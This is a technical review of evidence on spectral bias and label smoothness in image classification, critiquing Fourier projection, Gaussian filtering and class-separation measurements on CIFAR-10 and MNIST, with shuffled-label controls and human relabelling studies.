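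In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the class number, from 0 to 9, as the target. They trained both a fully connected network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 units and a small convolutional network to minimise the squared error. They followed only the peaks of the spectrum, because the transform treats the data as if they repeated end to end, and the artificial join distorts the frequencies between the peaks.

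Class numbers are a strange target for CIFAR-10. In the dataset's order a dog is 5, a frog 6 and a horse 7, which puts a frog halfway between a dog and a horse. Renumbering the classes would change the spectrum without changing the images.

The 2019 paper replaced the class numbers with ten separate outputs. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used two convolutional layers followed by several fully connected layers of 400 units, and trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. The network reached 98 per cent accuracy on the training images and 72 per cent on the test images. The paper shows the spectrum of the ninth output, which is "ship" in the dataset's usual order.

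The spectrum was largest at low $k$. To see what the network learned first, they picked several frequencies and tracked the relative error at each:

$$\Delta_F(k)=\frac{\lvert\hat h(k)-\hat y(k)\rvert}{\lvert\hat y(k)\rvert}$$

Here $\hat h(k)$ is the same transform with the network's output in place of the label. The error fell first at the lowest frequencies and later at higher ones. The paper reports similar behaviour for the other outputs and other directions.

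They also computed the spectrum for the training and test images together. Its power was again concentrated at low frequencies, where the training images alone gave nearly the same curve. From this they concluded claim 2, that the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels have much less power at high frequencies than at low ones.

### The same peak from shuffled labels

The 2019 paper has spectra for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the parity function, but none for shuffled labels. The result of that control is easy to calculate. Suppose that someone reassigns the CIFAR-10 labels at random, keeping 5,000 ships among the 50,000 training images. Each image then has a one in ten chance of being a "ship" wherever it lies, so the expected value of the transform is

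$$\mathbb{E}\,[\hat y(k)]=0.1\,\hat p(k),\qquad \hat p(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-2\pi i k x_j}$$

The function $\hat p$ is the transform of the projected images and doesn't depend on their labels. At $k=0$ every term in its sum equals 1, so $\hat p(0)=1$ and $\hat y(0)=0.1$. These values are exactly the same for the true labels, shuffled labels, and any other assignment with 5,000 ships.

At high $k$, the terms for the 5,000 ships each have length 1 and point in effectively random directions in the complex plane, so their sum has a length of about $\sqrt{5000}$, or 71. Dividing by the 50,000 images gives a noise floor of about 0.0014. At zero frequency every term equals 1, so any labelling with 5,000 ships produces a peak of 0.1, about 70 times the noise floor.

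The width of the peak also comes from the images. Suppose the projections follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fifth of their full range. Shuffled labels then give an expected amplitude of 0.045 at one cycle across the range, 0.004 at two cycles, and less than 0.0001 at three, which is far below the noise. Low frequencies would appear to dominate the plot, even though the shuffled labels have no relation to the images.

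The 2018 version has the same problem. Class numbers average 4.5, so shuffled labels give a peak of 4.5 at zero frequency. With 10,000 images, the noise floor is about 0.05.

A spectrum can have a tall peak at low frequencies even when most of its power is elsewhere. Suppose the projected images are evenly spaced and the labels are shuffled. The transform then has 50,000 independent coefficients, and their squares add up to the average of $y^2$, which is 0.1. The coefficient at zero contributes $0.1^2=0.01$, or 10 per cent of the total. The other 90 per cent is spread over 49,999 coefficients with a magnitude of about 0.0013 each, too small to see on a plot. Finding where the power lies requires adding up the squares over the whole frequency range, and Xu and colleagues don't report such a sum.

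A fairer measure would subtract the class frequency and transform $y_j-0.1$ instead of $y_j$. Shuffled labels would then give only noise at every frequency, and true labels would give

$$0.1\,\bigl[\hat p_{\text{ship}}(k)-\hat p(k)\bigr]$$

where $\hat p_{\text{ship}}$ is the transform of the projected ships alone. This expression compares the distribution of ships along the component with the distribution of all images. If ships tend to be brighter than other images, some signal will remain at low $k$, and it would be real evidence about the labels. How large it is for CIFAR-10 is unclear from the published plots, because they leave the class frequency in.

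The subtraction also affects the evidence about the order of learning. An untrained classifier typically gives each of the ten classes a probability near 0.1. The transform of its output is then $0.1\,\hat p(k)$, which matches that of the true labels at $k=0$. It also comes close at nearby frequencies if ships are spread along the component much as other images are. The network's early success at low frequencies may therefore come partly from starting with roughly the right class proportions.

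Xu and colleagues also found that the trained network's output reproduces the dominant low frequencies of the whole dataset, and took this as a sign of good generalisation. But the training images make up five sixths of the dataset. The network is 98 per cent accurate on those and 72 per cent on the rest, or about 94 per cent overall, so the low frequencies of its output would nearly match those of the dataset even if it generalised much worse.

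### One direction out of 3,072

The transform along the first principal component is the full transform restricted to one line through the origin of a 3,072-dimensional frequency space, so it doesn't show rapid variation in any other direction.

For example, suppose fine stripes in some direction perpendicular to the first principal component determine whether an image is a "ship", so that the label flips every time the image moves a short distance in that direction. Images with the same projection then include ships and non-ships in the usual proportions, and the method averages over them. The spectrum is the proportion of ships times $\hat p(k)$, which peaks at low $k$ even though the label function has a very high response frequency.

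Averaging removes most of the information in ordinary labels too. If the share of ships had a mean of 10 per cent and varied along the first component with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ship label would have a variance of $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The component would explain $0.03^2=0.0009$ of that, or 1 per cent. The other 99 per cent would come from differences between images with the same projection and would end up in the noise floor.

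Xu and colleagues say they added the filtering method because no one can check every informative direction. The similar results in other directions are weaker support than they seem, because all the lines pass through the origin, where the amplitude is always 0.1. Every direction therefore shows a low-frequency peak unless the experimenter first subtracts the class's proportion (0.1) from the labels.

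The measured peak also concerns much larger changes than the small perturbations in the argument. If the first component is roughly brightness, and the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of about 0.12, then the projections have a standard deviation of about 0.12 × √3,072, or 6.7, and one cycle across their full range would span about 33 units of Euclidean distance. The waves that could rise to their peak within a perturbation of 8/255 have at least 0.14 cycles per unit, or about five across the range. In the bell-curve example, the peak has disappeared into the noise by three cycles. The measured peak is therefore evidence about how the proportion of ships differs between dark and bright pictures, and has almost no bearing on whether tiny changes alter a label.

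### The filtering method

The filtering method uses all directions at once. Smoothing a function by averaging it over nearby points removes its high frequencies, so Xu and colleagues smooth the labels and treat the result as their low-frequency part. For each image $x_i$ they compute

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_{j} y_j\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/(2\delta)},\qquad y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$$

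The sum runs over the dataset, and $C_i$ is the sum of the weights, so $y_i^{\text{low}}$ is a weighted average of labels in which closer images have larger weights. The label $y_j$ is now a list of ten numbers with a 1 for the correct class. The parameter $\delta$ is the variance of the Gaussian and sets the width of the neighbourhood.

They trained a network on the original labels as usual. At each stage they smoothed its outputs in the same way and computed two relative errors:

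$$e_{\text{low}}=\left(\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i^{\text{low}}-h_i^{\text{low}}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i^{\text{low}}\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2},\qquad e_{\text{high}}=\left(\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i^{\text{high}}-h_i^{\text{high}}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i^{\text{high}}\rVert^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

If $e_{\text{low}}$ stays below $e_{\text{high}}$ for many values of $\delta$, the network fits the smooth part of the labels first.

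The experiments trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and VGG16, a standard 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. In every case, $e_{\text{low}}$ fell much faster than $e_{\text{high}}$.

They also compared the network's unsmoothed output with the smoothed labels. If the network learns the smooth part first, the distance between the two should fall, then rise as the network fits the remainder. It should start rising earlier for wider neighbourhoods, which keep less detail. Both predictions held. Both failed for a simulated learner that fits high frequencies first, so the check can come out negative.

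The width $\delta$ corresponds to a cutoff frequency. Smoothing with a Gaussian of variance $\delta$ multiplies the amplitude of a wave by $e^{-2\pi^2\delta\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert^2}$, where $\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert$ is its frequency in cycles per unit of distance. The amplitude falls to half at

$$\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert\approx\frac{0.19}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

One published CIFAR-10 example uses $\delta=4.3$, which gives a cutoff of about 0.09 cycles per unit, or one cycle every 11 units. The cutoff is gradual, so a wave at twice that frequency keeps a sixteenth of its amplitude.

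This conversion assumes that the average covers every point around an image. In practice the average covers only the images in the dataset, so the formula gives a true low-pass filter only if those images fill the neighbourhood densely.

### Each image is its own neighbour

The sum over $j$ includes the image $x_i$ itself, which is at distance zero and so has the full weight of 1. Whether this matters depends on how much weight the other images have.

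With $\delta=4.3$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, an image at a distance of 2 gets a weight of 0.63, one at a distance of 5 gets 0.05, and one at a distance of 10 gets less than 0.00001. The earlier estimate of 123 for the squared deviations within one image puts two equally bright but unrelated CIFAR-10 images about √246, or 15.7, apart. Each such image gets a weight of less than a trillionth, and all 50,000 together would make no visible difference.

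When the Gaussian is narrow enough, the "average" label for an image without unusually close neighbours is just its own label. The low-frequency part then equals the whole label and the high-frequency part is zero, however erratically the labels vary between images. A narrow Gaussian therefore makes any set of labels look entirely low-frequency, including shuffled ones.

This can't have happened to all the images in the experiments. If smoothing had left every label unchanged, the distance between the network's output and the smoothed labels would have kept falling as the network fitted its training data, but Xu and colleagues found that it rose again. Either enough images have close neighbours, or the pixel scaling was different. Still, the method mixes the similarity of neighbours' labels with the weight given to each image's own label, and the published errors don't separate the two.

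The calculation also shows that $e_{\text{low}}<e_{\text{high}}$ is a weak test early in training, because a network can pass it even when the labels are shuffled and have no relation to the images. Suppose the network has learned only to output 0.1 for every class, and each average covers ten images with equal weight, including the image itself. The smoothed shuffled labels then have an expected squared length of 0.19, of which 0.09 is random variation that the constant output misses, so $e_{\text{low}}$ is about $\sqrt{0.09/0.19}=0.69$. The constant output has no high-frequency part, so $e_{\text{high}}$ is exactly 1.

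The fast fall of $e_{\text{low}}$ over the rest of training is better evidence, and the simulated learner shows that the order could have been reversed. These networks seem to fit the smoother part of the CIFAR-10 labels first. To find out how much this depends on CIFAR-10, someone would have to repeat the measurement with shuffled labels and with the class frequency removed.

### Order of learning and share of power

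Claim 2 is about how much of the labels' power lies at low frequencies. The two errors don't measure this, because each is divided by the size of its own part. Even if 90 per cent of the power were high-frequency, $e_{\text{low}}$ could still fall first. The filtering experiments in the 2019 paper show only the order of learning, and the paper's statement that low frequencies dominate comes from the projections.

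The missing quantity appeared a year later. Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, defined the low-frequency ratio as the power of the smoothed labels divided by the power of the original ones:

$$\text{LFR}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i^{\text{low}}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2}$$

The quantity $1/\delta$ measures the filter's width in frequency, and the slope of the ratio against $1/\delta$ shows where the power is concentrated. For a sine wave, this slope peaks at a higher $1/\delta$ when the wave has a higher frequency, as it should.

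The ratio needs a baseline for the same reason as the projected spectrum. If each average covers $m$ equally weighted images, including the image itself, and two different images in the neighbourhood share a class with probability $q$, the expected ratio is

$$\frac{1}{m}+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{m}\Bigr)q$$

The first term comes from pairing each image with itself, and only $q$ depends on how the labels are arranged. Shuffled labels have $q=0.1$, so with ten neighbours their ratio is 0.19. If neighbours shared a class 30 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.37. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the shuffled-label figure for comparison. Leaving each image out of its own average removes the first term, and the remaining term measures how well the labels of nearby images predict an image's label, as in nearest-neighbour classification.

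Xu and Zhou trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet that differ in depth on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how the labels vary as a function of the outputs of a late hidden layer, and did not apply the ratio to the raw pixels. Before training, this function had more high-frequency power in the deeper networks. During training the power moved to lower frequencies, and it moved faster in the deeper networks. They argue that deeper networks train faster because the early layers turn the problem into a low-frequency one, which the last layers can learn quickly.

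This result concerns the network's learned feature space. Training tends to bring images of the same class close together in the late layers, so the labels vary slowly there even if they vary quickly in pixel space. Xu and Zhou found the same shift toward low frequencies when a network fitted the parity function, which they regard as a high-frequency problem. A low-frequency ratio measured near the end of a network is therefore no evidence that the labels are low-frequency in pixel space. Xu and Zhou do describe natural image classification as dominated by low frequencies, but they rely on earlier work for that claim.

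### Measures for scattered images

Several later authors have tried to define frequency for data that don't lie on a grid. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* uses the eigenfunctions of a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between data points. For 50,000 images, the kernel is a 50,000-by-50,000 table. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of values over the images, and those with large eigenvalues change little between similar images. Writing the labels as a weighted sum of these patterns gives a complete and finite spectrum.

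The drawback is that "frequency" now depends on the choice of kernel. *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that the kernel describing how very wide networks train has ordinary Fourier waves as its eigenfunctions if it depends only on the difference between two inputs and the inputs are spread uniformly, for instance over a sphere. CIFAR-10 images do not meet the second condition because they are far from uniformly spread in pixel space.

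Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, stayed with Fourier frequencies but improved on the filtering method in two ways. They subtract the target's mean, which removes the peak at zero frequency that any labels would produce. They also replace the Gaussian with a function that gives a sharp cutoff. Their measure of spectral bias is

$$\text{SB}=\frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}}$$

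where $E_{\text{low}}$ and $E_{\text{high}}$ are the contributions of low and high frequencies to the network's error. They place the cutoff so that exactly half of the target's variance lies below it. A bias of 0 means that the network fits both halves equally well. In one of their tests it stayed near 0.7, which means that 85 per cent of the error was at high frequencies.

The cutoff always splits the variance in half, so the definition can't show whether a target is mostly low-frequency. To determine that, one would have to compare the cutoff itself with a distance of interest, such as the 1.74 of a typical perturbation.

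Their tests used functions of one variable, and a single image treated as a function of two coordinates. They correctly say that the computation their method needs grows only linearly with dimension, but CIFAR-10 would raise other difficulties. The method needs the probability density of the data at each point, which they say is hard to estimate in general. The formula also contains the factor $(\omega_0/\pi)^d$, where $\omega_0$ is the cutoff in radians per unit and $d$ is the dimension. With $d=3{,}072$, raising the cutoff from 3.0 to 3.3 multiplies this factor by about $10^{127}$. Each image is also, again, its own neighbour. With a cutoff of 3, another image at a distance of 6 counts for about $e^{-54}$ as much, so the estimate would hardly depend on whether neighbouring images share a label.

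A recent comparison tested several such measures against functions of known frequency. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, study networks that learn to solve differential equations, and they needed to know how quickly certain functions of many variables oscillate. They tried three estimates:

- **Total variation** takes each point's $k$ nearest neighbours and averages the difference in value divided by the distance. It estimates the typical steepness of the function.
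- **Laplacian energy** links neighbouring points in a graph and adds up the squared differences along the links, relative to the total size of the function.
- **Projection** follows the same idea as the method of Xu and colleagues, averaged over several directions.

On artificial functions with known frequencies, sampled at random points, total variation recovered the relative frequencies accurately, and Laplacian energy put them in roughly the right order. The projection method missed the rising trend with every set of directions tried. That is a bad sign for CIFAR-10, because the sample points all lay close to a single line, which should have suited a method that looks along one direction at a time. The method also gave different answers for different sets of directions that span the same space.

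Even so, Heinlein and Taraz treat the two better measures as heuristics, saying they are "not aware of a reliable method" for measuring the frequency of a function of many variables from scattered samples. They use the estimates only to see trends within one problem, and do not compare problems with different numbers of input dimensions. The same caution would apply to comparing MNIST, with 784 dimensions, and CIFAR-10, with 3,072.

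The graph-based measures suit labels better than a fixed Gaussian does, because they leave out the image itself. In the Laplacian energy, the weights also adjust to the neighbours' distances. If all of an image's neighbours are equally distant, each gets a weight of 0.61 whatever the distance. For a label that is 1 for ships and 0 for everything else, both measures reduce to counting how often neighbouring images have different labels, weighted by distance. If the labels were shuffled, two neighbours' labels would differ 18 per cent of the time ($2\times0.1\times0.9$), and the true labels count as smoother only to the extent that they differ less often than that.

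## Distances between images of different classes

Claim 3 is that small perturbations of an image rarely change its label. Researchers quantify this by measuring class separation, the distance from an image to the nearest image in the dataset with a different label. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differed by at most 8/255 in any pixel value, a barely visible change would turn one into the other.

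Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* to settle whether networks trained to resist adversarial examples must lose accuracy on ordinary images. Such networks usually do lose some, and several researchers had argued that the loss was unavoidable. It would be if the classes overlapped, or came so close together that a small perturbation could move an image from one class to another.

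### The measured separations

They used four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with nine classes). For each training and test image, they used an exact nearest-neighbour search to find the closest training image with a different label, by maximum-pixel distance. The table gives the smallest distance for the training and test images of each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

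| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual perturbation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 (54/255) in at least one of their 3,072 values. That is nearly seven times the usual perturbation radius. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figure for the training and test images combined.

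The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labeled "one" and once labeled "five", so the separation of the full dataset is zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training examples. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three pictures that each appear once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two noisy images. CIFAR-10 needed no cleaning. *OCCAM* (2024) also found no duplicates with conflicting labels in CIFAR-10, but it found 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, and 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images.

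The smallest distance between images of different classes depends on a single pair of images, and adding images can lower it but never raise it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a minimum of 0.27 for a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 for the whole dataset. Nobody knows what the minimum would be for ten million images collected in the same way.

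The margin is also much smaller in Euclidean distance. For the same 10,000 images, the smallest Euclidean distance between classes is 3.61. A perturbation of 8/255 can move an image by up to 1.74, so perturbing both images in a pair that close could nearly eliminate the distance between them.

### Why separated classes allow a stable classifier

If the two closest images of different classes are $2r$ apart, then $r$ is the largest perturbation radius at which a classifier can be correct and stable on every image. At any larger radius, the midpoint between those two images is within that radius of both, so it would need both labels.

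Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can achieve this radius. Let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from a point $x$ to the nearest image of class $i$. The classifier gives $x$ the class with the smallest $d_i(x)$. The proof has four steps:

1. Take an image $x$ of class $y$. It is at distance zero from its own class, so $d_y(x)=0$. Every other class is at least $2r$ away, so $d_j(x)\ge 2r$ for all $j\ne y$. The classifier is therefore right on $x$.
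2. Move $x$ by some distance $s$ smaller than $r$, to a new point $x'$. By the triangle inequality, no $d_i$ can change by more than $s$.
3. Hence $d_y(x')\le s<r$, while $d_j(x')\ge 2r-s>r$.
4. Class $y$ is still the nearest, so the classifier gives $x'$ the same label as $x$.

For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius. Each function $d_i$ also varies slowly, because its slope is at most 1. Separation therefore shows that some slowly varying function fits the labels of these images, but not that this function is the true label function.

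The proof requires the distance to every image of a class, including any that could appear in the future. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing datasets and so don't imply perfect accuracy or robustness on new images. They expect that closer pairs exist but are too rare to appear in the test sets.

With only a training set available, the classifier becomes the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training image. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, had already proved this for two classes. They looked for the function with the smallest maximum slope that is at least 1 on one class's training points and at most −1 on the other's. One solution is

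$$g(x)=\frac{d(x,X^-)-d(x,X^+)}{d(X^+,X^-)}$$

where $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the two sets of training points. Its slope never exceeds 2 divided by the separation, which no function meeting the conditions can improve on. It is positive exactly when the nearest training point is in $X^+$. The flattest function that fits the training labels is therefore no better at classifying new images than the nearest-neighbour rule.

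### Random labels are separated too

Two different photographs are far apart in maximum-pixel distance whatever they show, because one pixel that differs a lot is enough to make this distance large. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between two unrelated values has a standard deviation of about 0.28 and is within 8/255 of zero about 9 per cent of the time. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so an image contains far fewer than 3,072 independent values. Even with only 35, the chance that two unrelated images agree to within 8/255 on all of them is about $10^{-37}$, and the training set has only about $10^9$ pairs of images.

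The maximum-pixel distance is large for almost any pair of images, so it gives little information about classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) therefore used Euclidean distance instead, and averaged the smallest 10 per cent of distances within each class so that the result would not depend on one pair.

Yang and colleagues include the necessary control in their appendix, where they assign labels to the same images at random and repeat the search. The table shows distances between training images, averaged over the whole training set.

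| Dataset | Smallest, true labels | Smallest, random labels | Average, true labels | Average, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

Yang and colleagues correctly emphasise that the smallest distances are larger with the true labels than with random ones, but the averages hardly differ, except on MNIST. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the nearest image with a different label is at a distance of 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones.

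The random CIFAR-10 labels also satisfy the theorem. Half of 0.125 is about 0.062, twice the usual radius, so some classifier gives all 50,000 training images their random labels and keeps each label under any perturbation of up to 0.062. On new images it would be right 10 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. Random MNIST labels also satisfy the theorem at the usual radius of 0.1, though only just. The large separation of CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects how far apart photographs are, and is only weak evidence that its labels vary slowly.

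### Near-duplicates

The smallest distance between training images with different labels falls from 0.212 to 0.125 when the labels are random. Every pair with different true labels is at least 0.212 apart, so the two images at 0.125 must belong to the same class. They are probably two versions of one photograph.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such pairs. Shifting or recolouring a picture can change its pixels a great deal, so pixel distance would have missed many of these pairs. Barz and Denzler instead trained a small convolutional network on the training set and found the nearest training image to each test image in the network's feature space. One person then inspected the pairs in order of increasing distance and stopped after 20 different-looking pairs in a row.

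One search of CIFAR-10 found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25 per cent of the test images. None were exact copies. Most were the same camera shot with a change of colour, position or scale. Frogs had the most duplicates (59) and cats the fewest (11). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a stricter standard for what counts as a distinct image and found about 800 near-duplicates, or 8 per cent of the test set.

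A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the test images that had a duplicate in the training set, compared with 5.3 per cent on the whole test set. This would be very unlikely unless the duplicates had the same label. Random labelling gives nine out of ten of these pairs different labels, which would explain why the smallest distance between classes drops. Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set, so nobody has confirmed that the two images at distance 0.125 are duplicates.

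Near-duplicates support claim 3, since they are slightly altered images that kept their labels. But the alterations are few and ordinary, such as crops and colour shifts, and an attacker would choose very different ones. The duplicates also account for little of the networks' success on new images. When Barz and Denzler replaced them with fresh images, the average error of six architectures rose by only 0.41 percentage points. Using the stricter count lowers estimated accuracy by about 0.6 points.

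### The space between the images

Separation concerns pairs of images in the dataset, but Claim 3 is about all the altered versions of an image within the perturbation radius, which are not in the dataset. The theorem labels these altered images by a rule that people might disagree with.

On MNIST, changes smaller than half the separation between classes can change an image's true label. Half the separation is 0.37, so the theorem's classifier keeps its label under any change of at most 0.3 per pixel. But Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 100 digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, and people agreed on a new label for 21 of them. Since people define the true labels, the classifier is wrong on those 21 images because it keeps the original labels.

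A larger dataset would not necessarily reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite dataset prepared this way might contain none of their altered digits. The measured distance between classes would then stay large, even though smaller changes can alter a digit's label. The same could be true of CIFAR-10, which also leaves out ambiguous objects.

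Claim 3 may still be true at 8/255, which is less than a third of CIFAR-10's half-separation. But it needs evidence from people looking at perturbed images, because distances between unperturbed images can't establish it.

### Why stability at 8/255 doesn't settle the labels of new images

If claim 3 is entirely true, no perturbation of up to 8/255 changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image. A learner could use this to extend each training label to a small region around its image, but that helps only if new images fall inside those regions.

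The random-label control gives a good estimate of how often a test image lies within the perturbation radius, 0.031, of any training image. With random labels, the nearest training image has a different label nine times out of ten, so the distance to the nearest differently labelled image is usually the distance to the nearest image overall. For CIFAR-10 test images, the measured distance averages 0.475, which is 15 times the radius, and its smallest value is 0.098, three times the radius. If two test images had been within 0.031 of a training image, there would have been a 99 per cent chance of at least one pair having different random labels, and the smallest measured distance would then have been 0.031 or less.

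Label stability within a radius of 8/255 therefore determines the labels of practically none of the 10,000 test images. Networks still classify about 95 per cent of them correctly, so they must use some regularity that extends far beyond that radius.

The simplest assumption about larger distances is that an image has the same label as its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is. Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *CIFAR-10*, tested nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels and got 33.86 per cent accuracy. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted pixel values, got 37.5 per cent, and their convolutional networks got about 93 per cent.

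Reducing each image to its leading principal components improved accuracy, which peaked at 41.78 per cent with 30 components and fell to 34.93 per cent with 10. For photographs, the leading components are mostly coarse patterns of light and colour. Fine detail therefore seems to add more noise than information to the distance between two images, even though a trained network can use it.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers do badly because pixel distance barely distinguishes between classes. On average, the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, hardly more than the distance to the nearest image of any class. A photograph of a white cat on grass may be closer to one of a white dog on grass than to one of a black cat indoors.

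Under a distance that matched human judgement, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would make no errors. Knowing that labels vary slowly relative to *some* distance therefore doesn't help a learner that hasn't found a suitable one.

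### How many examples a slowly varying function needs

A learner could instead make the weaker assumption that the label function has a limited slope, and collect enough examples to determine the function. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet calculated how far chance can mislead a learner who considers every function with a slope of at most 1. Their measure uses two random samples of $n$ points from the same distribution. It finds the function whose average differs most between the samples, since a learner could mistake that difference for a real pattern. For points in a cube with $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is at least 3, the difference shrinks in proportion to

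$$n^{-1/d}$$

and they show that this rate cannot be improved. To halve the difference, a learner needs $2^d$ times as many examples. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions, and $2^{3072}$ times as many in the full pixel space of CIFAR-10.

This calculation is too pessimistic for photographs, which occupy only a tiny part of pixel space. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) estimated how many dimensions the images effectively occupy in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*. In $d$ dimensions, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ as the number of points $n$ grows. They measured this distance in random subsets of different sizes and solved for $d$, getting about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

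In 35 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours would take $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion, times as many images. If the maximum-pixel distance shrinks at the same rate, bringing the nearest training image from 0.475 to within 0.031 (8/255) of a typical test image would take about $10^{41}$ times as many. No collection of photographs will ever be dense enough for label stability at 8/255 to determine the labels of new photographs.

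Spigler and colleagues also measured how quickly the error falls as the number of training images, $n$, grows. They trained kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between images, to distinguish two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. The error fell as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.1. For MNIST, where the task was to separate odd digits from even ones, $\beta$ was about 0.4. Two different kernels gave essentially the same exponents, and so did a classification method in place of regression.

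At these rates, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many images for CIFAR-10 and 6 times as many for MNIST. Even the CIFAR-10 rate is much faster than a limited slope alone would guarantee. The guaranteed exponent is 1/35, or 0.03, with 35 dimensions and 0.0003 with 3,072. The labels must therefore be more regular than a limited slope requires.

To estimate how much more regular, Spigler and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which the target is a random smooth function sampled on a regular grid. If the kernel is smooth enough, the exponent depends only on the target and the dimension. Their smoothness index, roughly the number of times the target can be differentiated, is

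$$s=\frac{\beta d}{2}$$

With all 3,072 dimensions, the CIFAR-10 exponent gives an index of about 150, which they consider unrealistic. With 35 dimensions, the index is about 1.75. This is more plausible but only suggestive, because real labels jump from one class to another and photographs don't lie on a grid.

Another measurement by Spigler and colleagues bears directly on claim 2 and doesn't depend on the grid. They wrote the labels as a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, ordered from slowest-varying to fastest, and added up the label power beyond the $n$th one. This sum fell as $n^{-0.36}$ for MNIST but only as $n^{-0.07}$ for CIFAR-10, close to the exponents of the measured learning curves.

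This spectrum covers more than one direction in pixel space, unlike the projection method. Using the first 10,000 eigenfunctions instead of the first 100 reduces the remaining power by 81 per cent for MNIST and by 28 per cent for CIFAR-10. Random labels would have their power spread evenly over all the eigenfunctions, so the CIFAR-10 labels are weighted towards the slow ones. But much of their power is in a long tail of faster ones, which is not what people usually mean by "low-frequency dominated".

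## People relabelling perturbed images

Claim 3 is about what people see, so the direct test is to show people perturbed images and ask what is in them. This test may seem unnecessary because a CIFAR-10 label names the object that was photographed. Sensor noise, a slight blur or a change in lighting alters the pixels but not the object, so the label should stay the same.

But replacing the whole picture with static also leaves the object where it was. If the label is a fact about the original scene, no perturbation can change it, and claim 3 is trivially true. The claim is substantive only if the label is whatever people see in the picture. Under that definition, the argument still covers the changes that cameras and weather produce, but not a change computed to make a horse look like a dog.

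### Labels that people dispute before any perturbation

People usually agree on the labels of unperturbed images, but not always. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image by how far these judgements depart from the dataset's label, and more than 80 per cent score below 0.1.

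In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), six students labelled each test image without a time limit, with an average accuracy of 93.91 per cent. All six agreed with the dataset on 7,929 images, at least four disagreed with it on 214, and all six disagreed on 29. The hardest images seemed to be those of similar animals, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses, more than blurred or noisy pictures. Where the students and the dataset disagreed, the experiment can't show which was wrong.

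For those 214 images, about 2 per cent of the test set, it makes little sense to ask whether a perturbation preserves the label. A relabelling study therefore needs people to label the clean versions too, or existing doubts about the labels will be mistaken for effects of the perturbation.

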